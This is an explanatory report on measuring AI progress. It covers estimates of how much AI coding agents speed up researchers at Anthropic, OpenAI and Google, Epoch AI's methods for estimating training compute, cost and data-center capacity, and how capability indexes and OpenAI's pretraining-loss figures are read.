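The formula assumes a particular balance between code and other work. Kwa varied this assumption with a number σ, which is low when extra code helps little without more of the other work, and high when code can easily replace that work.

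| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes because researchers produce eight times as much code in every row. When code is of little use by itself, they move their time to other work, so only an enormous speedup could produce that much code. A modest speedup is enough when code easily replaces other work, because they then code nearly all day. Kwa then assumed that AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, which lowered the result to between 2.3 and 2.7 times, and settled on about 2.5.

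All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more code per job when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as much. If that also holds at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate falls to about two. Researchers may also be writing code of little use, or writing it because it has become fun.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, agreed that a doubling was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which by Kwa's formula would increase output by a factor of only about 1.6.

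Kwa's best reply is to the objection that AI writes wordier code. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then eight times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code, so a change in style cannot explain much of the rise. This does not answer Rush's point about low-value code, since people could easily write more of it as agents improve.

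Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa sees no contradiction, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one proposed formula, researchers who produce 2.8 times as much would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.8.

### Work inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 21, 2026), by the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam, argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can do in real work. Naam used company data to estimate the length of task that models could complete with 80% success, then compared it with the length predicted by the same models' benchmark scores. The predicted length was 33 times the estimate based on OpenAI's data and 41 times the estimate based on Google's. Naam's earlier article, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September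 2026), questioned whether AI would rapidly improve itself.

For the benchmark side, Naam used projections that convert models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons, not METR's own measurements. The projected 80% horizon for the strongest model on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

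OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Its main result, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a 79% success rate on checking training runs but a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the running of finished models.

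An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is compatible with success on nearly half of three-hour tasks. Under METR's logistic formula, both figures fit a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and a slope β of about 0.6, which is flatter than the 0.8 to 1 typical of METR's 2025 data. OpenAI's agents seem to fail some short tasks and complete many long ones. On the same rough calculation, the gap between benchmarks and work would be 12 to 17 times at 50% success, which is still large but about a third to a half of Naam's 33.

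Agents with short time horizons can also produce a lot of output. In September, OpenAI said its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, according to Fortune (2026). Many agents doing short tasks in parallel could produce that much, but as with METR's transcripts, the total does not show how much of the work was worth doing.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, supports Naam's broader conclusion. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google, and reported that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

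Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. That comparison covers only four months, and researchers change what they delegate as agents improve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks over 2026. If the tasks within each length band are also getting harder, success rates will rise more slowly than ability.

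### Three objections to the comparison

Naam's essay takes up three objections from critics. One is that the Capabilities Index may not be the right measure. Converting an index score into hours adds error to METR's own, and the converted horizons go beyond the range where METR trusted its original suite. But even if the conversion made horizons three times too long, the gap would be 11-fold instead of 33-fold. The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. Moss's analysis, which put METR's 80% horizons at about ten times too long, would cut the gap to about threefold, but most of METR's own checks suggested the horizons were too short.

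Another objection is that OpenAI's and Google's data may understate what the best AI can do, because Anthropic may be far ahead of them. Anthropic does seem to lead on benchmarks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in late 2025 and that it has since overtaken OpenAI. But Anthropic's lead cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's agents with predictions for the same models. It is relevant to the larger ratios of 133 and 177, which use the strongest model from any company.

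Anthropic has published less detailed data on its internal use of AI than OpenAI has, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's lead extends to everyday work. Naam calls this lack of detail irresponsible. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that the highest level on Anthropic's chart of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. He also warns that delegating tasks to AI does not by itself mean faster progress.

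The last objection is that some tasks researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone, for instance because the underlying idea is wrong. Such tasks would lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. For example, a model with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours on possible tasks has an 80% horizon of four hours on those tasks. If 15% of all tasks are impossible, it needs to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon drops to one hour, while its 50% horizon drops only to about 11 hours. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

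Impossible tasks would also flatten the curve, as in the calculation from OpenAI's figures. METR's suite contains few of them because someone has usually completed each task or at least judged it doable. A fair comparison of the agents would require knowing how often OpenAI's researchers succeed at the same work. But a researcher's job includes noticing when a task can't be done, and an agent that keeps trying has failed to do that.

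Part of the gap may also come from a difference in how human time is measured. METR uses the time a newcomer to a project would take, while OpenAI's two to four hours are what a researcher would need. On METR's own code, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as staff. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a three-hour task there would count as 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold, though OpenAI's agents would be no more useful to its researchers.

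Naam credits Kinniment and colleagues with trying to close the gap between benchmarks and real work in their November update, but wants forecasters to rely on companies' records of real use. Companies decide which of those records to publish, and their researchers choose which tasks to give to AI.

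## Epoch AI's data on compute, cost and data centers

Companies decide which records of their AI use to publish, but they can't hide everything that goes into building AI. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and buildings that show up in satellite images. Epoch AI combines this evidence with what developers disclose to estimate how much computing power goes into AI, what it costs and how fast both are growing. Most of its figures depend on several uncertain inputs, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

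### The database of models

Epoch AI bases its trends in training compute on a database of AI models that goes back to 1950. *Records* lists 3,731 models in the database. *Inclusion* requires reliable documents showing that a model exists and matters to machine learning. The model must also learn from data and have been trained. The database leaves out one historically important early theory of how neural networks might learn because nobody trained a model for it.

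Epoch AI marks 30% of the models as notable. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance, or a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the record cost, whichever is higher. Staff can also add models at their discretion. The citation threshold was 1,000 in 2024, so the "notable models" in older Epoch AI charts are a somewhat different group from today's.

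Only 38% of the models have a compute figure. The gaps are unlikely to be random, because the companies that train the largest models now disclose very little about them. Epoch AI grades each entry by how far off it could be:

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | The developer reports the figure or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
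| Likely | within a factor of 10 | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format the chips used |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry. Epoch AI's central estimate is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a factor of 31 either way gives a range of about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The bottom of that range is twice the compute of GPT-3, and the top is above that of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Such errors matter less for a trend than for a single model. Independent errors largely cancel out across many models, and an error that affects all models equally changes the level of the trend but not its slope.

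### Two ways to estimate training compute

Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, for Epoch AI to estimate its compute in two ways. One is to count the operations that the model's design requires:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs backward through the model to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through two trillion tokens, so the estimate is 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

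The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their running time and peak speed, then correct for utilization, the share of that peak speed that the training run achieves. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia's A100, the equivalent of 1,000 chips running for 72 days, or 6.19 million seconds. Each chip can do 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Epoch AI set utilization at 40%, which gives

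1,000 × 6.19 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The two estimates differ by 9%. Utilization is the least certain part of the hardware estimate, because large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%. For Llama 2, that range gives estimates from 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 9.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it knows the design.

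The agreement on Llama 2 is some evidence that the formulas work, but it is little evidence about closed models, whose developers may publish neither the design nor the chip time. For some of these, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models with known compute and reads off how much a model with the same scores would have needed. This assumes that every developer gets about the same performance out of each operation, so a company with better training methods would seem to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI labels these estimates so that nobody uses them to study how compute affects performance, which would be circular.

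### Fitting a growth rate

Epoch AI finds a growth rate as METR does for time horizons, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date. With base-10 logarithms, a slope of 0.7 a year means fivefold annual growth. The answer depends heavily on which models go in. Epoch AI tried several choices on data up to May 2024:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
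|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1 times | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top 10 by compute at release | from 2010 | 5.3 times | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top 10, without AlphaGo | after 2018 | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 |
| Top 10, with AlphaGo | after 2018 | 3.3 times | 2.8–4.1 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5 times | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0 times | 3.1–7.3 |

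Over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies compute by about 390, and growth of 9.5 times a year multiplies it by about 77,000. Language models have the highest rate because they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around 2020. Their growth then slowed, so extending the 9.5 rate beyond that point would overestimate their compute.

Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from Google DeepMind, makes later growth in compute look slower because they were so large for their time. They used most of their compute to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves them out of its preferred estimate because they have little in common with today's models, which is reasonable, but this choice alone raises the estimated growth rate from 3.3 to 4.2.

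Growth estimates for short periods are even less reliable. For notable models released after February 2022, the central estimate was 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8, so two years of data are too little to tell a sharp slowdown from a doubling of the pace.

Epoch AI estimated that training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year. To check this, it extrapolated from GPT-3, released in May 2020, to March 2023 and got between 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, close to its estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4. This test is weaker than it looks because the growth rate came partly from data that included GPT-4, and GPT-4's compute is a speculative estimate. With only the data available before GPT-3, the growth rate would have been 3.2 times a year for notable models or 6.9 for the top ten, and the forecast for March 2023 would have been between about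 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that three main factors drive growth in compute. Each year since 2018, developers of the largest models have used about 1.7 times as many chips, trained for 1.5 times as long and used chips that were 1.4 times as fast. Together, these multiply compute by 3.6 a year, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI found by fitting compute directly. The estimates differ because many models lack data on one or more of the three factors, so each fit covers a different set of models. The results change little when the analysis covers the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10.

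### Current trends in compute, cost and training time

As of November 5, 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. It defines frontier models as the five largest at each date, while the 2024 analysis used the ten largest.

The largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a record run one year later would use about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Either nobody has completed such a run or nobody has disclosed enough for Epoch AI to recognize it. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had little data on closed frontier models released after early 2025, so the fivefold rate is better evidence about growth up to early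 2025 than about growth in the past 18 months.

The cost of training the largest models is growing 3.5 times a year. Compute is growing 5 times a year, which implies that each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's separate data on chips, which show performance per dollar improving 1.49 times a year since 2023. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, had estimated slower growth in costs, equivalent to 2.8 times a year. Cost figures exist for only 6% of the models in the database, and they cover chip depreciation and electricity during training but not staff salaries.

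Epoch AI found that training runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 (interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 frontier language models with known training times. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer could instead wait, use better chips and methods, and still finish with a better model. It estimates that the trend will reach that limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

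### How much of the world's computing power the leading developers use

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The range mostly reflects uncertainty about the world total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The three companies probably had fewer than 4 million between them.

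Including the AI labs of Google and Meta raises the share, but it probably stays below half. This figure is less certain because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as recommending content, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. Epoch AI first guessed that each lab gets about half of its parent company's capacity. It calls all these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

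The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. At those rates, two companies with a combined 20% share would hold 40% after about two and a half years. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, which is slower growth than in the 2023 boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

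### Tracking data centers from satellite images and permits

Epoch AI often learns of a new data center from the news or a company announcement, and sometimes finds one while looking for another. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and found freshly cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: large outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

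Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent but blurry. They are good enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch AI buys sharper images, in which a pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw:

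computing power draw = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Air-quality permits provide separate evidence. Builders generally have to apply for one because diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit gives the number and size of the generators. Generator capacity doesn't always match a site's full demand, especially at the largest data centers.

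Epoch AI then has to convert power into computing capacity, which depends on the type of chip. Companies seldom name their chips, and a building would look the same from above whichever chips it held, so Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of what the company was buying about three months earlier. A wrong guess can cause a large error in the capacity estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal about 121,000 H100s.

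Epoch AI estimates the cost of a data center by multiplying its power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and the rest is for construction and land. It uses the same rate regardless of chip type or local wages, so differences between its cost estimates mostly reflect differences in power.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year. The record rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in late May 2026. By November it was 1.5 million, at Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that xAI became part of.

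Epoch AI fitted the trend to only ten observations. It expects its estimates of a record site's capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its estimates of the opening date to be within three months. To account for errors of this size, it randomly altered the data 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. The middle 90% of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months.

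The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity can grow faster than power because newer chips do more computing per watt. Its growth is also uneven. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it projects that two much larger sites will begin to bring the record back to the trend.

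### Checking the estimates

From an image of seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's cooling model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit document. At sites where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that reference value. That range is probably too narrow, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference values. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

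Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. They caught the error because the figure was far too high for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind could go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which is the step that went wrong in Wisconsin.

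OpenAI offers the best check on the estimates of what developers use. In 2025 it disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents, which Epoch AI converts into chips using Nvidia's sales. The press had separately reported what OpenAI spends on cloud computing, which Epoch AI converts using rental prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares the two:

| End of year | From disclosed power (90% interval) | From reported spending (90% interval) |
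|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The 2025 figures, in H100-equivalents, are nearly identical. The 2024 figures differ by about a third, though their intervals overlap. Both starting figures ultimately describe OpenAI's own accounts, so the comparison is a better test of Epoch AI's conversions than of OpenAI's disclosure.

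The same comparison for Anthropic is less reassuring. Its power capacity at the end of 2025 was about three quarters of OpenAI's, according to an OpenAI memo to investors, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for the custom chips that Amazon and Google supply. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI relies mainly on the memo and widens the interval to allow for error.

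Training compute for closed models is harder to check than the size of a data center building. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 still depends on secondhand reports of what hardware was used and for how long.

### What public traces miss

Epoch AI's data center database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with an interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are easier to find. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so the missing capacity probably affects the record less than any total, though Epoch AI thinks it has missed at least one past record holder. The data behind the June trend also contain an entry named "TEST for cooling quantities", whose figures duplicate those of Google's Omaha site. The entry is far too small to affect the record, but adding up the whole table would count Omaha twice.

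Some data centers are also hard to assess from the outside. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Even when Epoch AI knows a building's capacity, it may not know who rents it or what they use it for. The largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, since its owner can split the chips among several jobs, including serving users.

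The model database records the compute used to train a finished model, but not the compute used for earlier experiments or for answering users' requests afterward. Final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The database also usually omits models that a company trains but never releases. If developers move more of their chips to experiments or unreleased models, the published trend in training compute could slow while their total compute for AI research keeps growing at the old rate.

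## Capability indexes and companies' own training data

Compute and cost describe the inputs to AI models. To track the models' capabilities over time, an evaluator needs a measure that still works after any single benchmark saturates. A capability index combines many benchmarks, so it can place a model from 2023 and one from late 2026 on the same scale.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

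The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its basic equation gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, the ECI value that Epoch AI publishes. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. As in METR's time-horizon formula, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

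METR sets a task's difficulty in advance, based on how long people need to complete it. ECI has no such outside measure. Epoch AI explained when it launched the index that a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. Despite this apparent circularity, capability and difficulty can be compared across benchmarks because some models have taken several of them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.07. If model A scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second, the second is about 20 points harder. If model B scores 80% on the second, it is about 20 points more capable than A. The equation then predicts that B would score 94% on the first benchmark, which it never took.

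The slopes of real benchmarks differ. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in slope.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

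ARC-AGI separates models sharply when their ability is close to its difficulty, but it barely separates much stronger or weaker models. WeirdML is less precise but can separate models over a wider range of ability.

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. In November 2026 it moved to a Bayesian method, which estimates how plausible each combination of values is, given the scores. The published ECI is the average of a model's plausible values, with a range that covers 90% of them. The method does not use release dates or compute. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

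*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives direct comparison between models as one reason for the switch. Epoch AI can now estimate, for example, a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The new method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

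The index also has a weakness, described in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). The method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. By the equation, a model expected to score 99.9% on ARC-AGI is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one expected to score 99% is only 22 points above it. Epoch AI's allowance for noise reduces the effect, but the value used in place of 100% can still matter for the strongest models.

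### What a point is worth

| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (121–130) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 (141–144) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 (159–165) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the record combined score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. No single benchmark could show this, because one that GPT-4 could partly solve would be too easy to measure Fable 5.2. A combined score also gives developers less reason to train for any one test.

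Epoch AI's capability index uses a unit with no everyday meaning, so a manager can't tell from a 14-point gain which jobs a model can now do. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff. Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to anything outside them, whereas METR's time horizon has an interpretable unit but requires a human completion time for every task.

What an extra point means for a test score depends on the test. Under the equation, 14 extra points multiply the odds (the percentage scored divided by the percentage missed) by about 3 on WeirdML and about 19 on ARC-AGI.

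A single number also summarizes models well only if they differ mainly in overall ability. It would describe people poorly, since most find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

### Scales without natural intervals

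Critics of these scales accept that they can rank models but object to drawing conclusions from the size of the gaps between scores. A thermometer's degrees are equal steps in a physical quantity, but nothing outside the index shows that going from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as going from 160 to 170.

Under ECI's equation, going from 50% to 80% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 80% to about 94%, because each step multiplies the odds by four. This is a result of choosing the S-shaped logistic curve rather than a finding about AI. With the curve of the normal distribution, another common choice, the second step would be about 14% smaller than the first. The broad picture would be much the same with any sensible curve.

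A bigger problem is that people write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. Statistical methods can separate the two changes only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. If newer benchmarks depart systematically from that curve, part of the apparent progress will come from changes in the tests.

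Claims about acceleration depend more than any others on how a scale is spaced. For the same models, METR's time horizons curve sharply upward when plotted in hours, while ECI scores rise by a steady 14 points a year. Neither scale is the natural one for measuring capability.

Epoch AI dealt with part of this in April 2026 by using the logarithm of time horizons and testing how well eight growth curves fitted to earlier data predicted later data. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions for ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The agreement among these three measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and one change in training methods could raise them together.

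METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment and colleagues describe how they model it in an appendix to their November 2026 update on skills relevant to AI research. ECI is meant to measure general capability and includes benchmarks from well outside that area.

### What OpenAI's loss data show

Companies also have their models' pretraining loss, a measure that outsiders can't produce. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 for the first model and 1.67 for the second.

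On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki wanted companies to pace their development by "common limits" based partly on loss.

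Two days later METR published its own analysis of the numbers, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the eight months after the break than in the four years before it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

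A faster fall in loss is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so steady growth in compute should bring smaller and smaller improvements.

Measurement problems could explain some of the break. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token covers more text, each is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. That could distort the early part of the curve, but the tokenizer changed well before 2026. METR cannot rerun these measurements because the models and the code belong to OpenAI.

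The break may also be real but temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have considered a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim certainty but calls this the hypothesis to beat. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits this explanation, since loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

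Anthropic's data provide a partial check. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR then updated its analysis to say that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026. It said the change was less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Under gw's account, this would be expected if OpenAI was catching up and Anthropic had less to catch up on. But the two companies use different text, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

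### Why the indexes show no break

ECI and MCI show no matching break in trend. In Epoch AI's table, the record score rose from 156 in early February 2026 to 162 in early June. It would have risen by about five points at 14 points a year, and by more than 30 at seven times that rate.

The lack of natural intervals can't explain this on its own. If ECI were simply loss on a different scale, some smooth function g would convert one into the other, and their speeds would obey

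speed of ECI = g′(loss) × speed of loss

The loss is almost the same just before and just after a sudden break, so g′ is too. A sevenfold jump in one speed would therefore appear as a sevenfold jump in the other. A change of scale can bend a line gradually but can't remove a corner. However, 13 models are too few to show whether OpenAI's curve has a true corner or a quick bend.

A model's capability score is not a function of its loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which loss doesn't measure. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal and barely changed the loss.

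nostalgebraist found that the 2024 speedup in the ECI record came from OpenAI's models, and suspects that this speedup and Anthropic's later one both reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

On December 5, METR proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI models' perplexity and their capability scores, in a short note by Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), summarizes the note. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher by using tokens better while its loss stays flat. The balance between these two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.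 METR's *Notes* describes such notes as "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation", and METR says this one doesn't necessarily reflect its view.

The explanation easily accounts for the years when loss was flat and ECI rose. It fits the period since February less easily, because the gains from using tokens well would have to shrink just as prediction improved. Suppose that, of ECI's earlier gain of 14 points a year, one point came from better prediction and 13 from better use of tokens. If prediction then improved seven times as fast, it would add seven points a year, and ECI would keep its old pace only if the other gains fell to seven. This could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining.

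If the other gains had stayed at 13, ECI would now be rising by 20 points a year. Over four months, that is two points more than the old trend, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A break in the trend could therefore be too small to see. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about six points above the 14-point trend extended from June's record. But it is a single score from an Anthropic model, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's loss.

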